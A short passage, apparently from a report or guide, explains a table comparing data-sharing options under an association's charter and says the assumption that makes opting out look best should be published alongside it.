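The first column shows how far each option carries out the charter's sharing policy, and the other columns show what happens to the members. Opting out looks best here only because the research can use any number of records, so the association should publish that assumption with the table.
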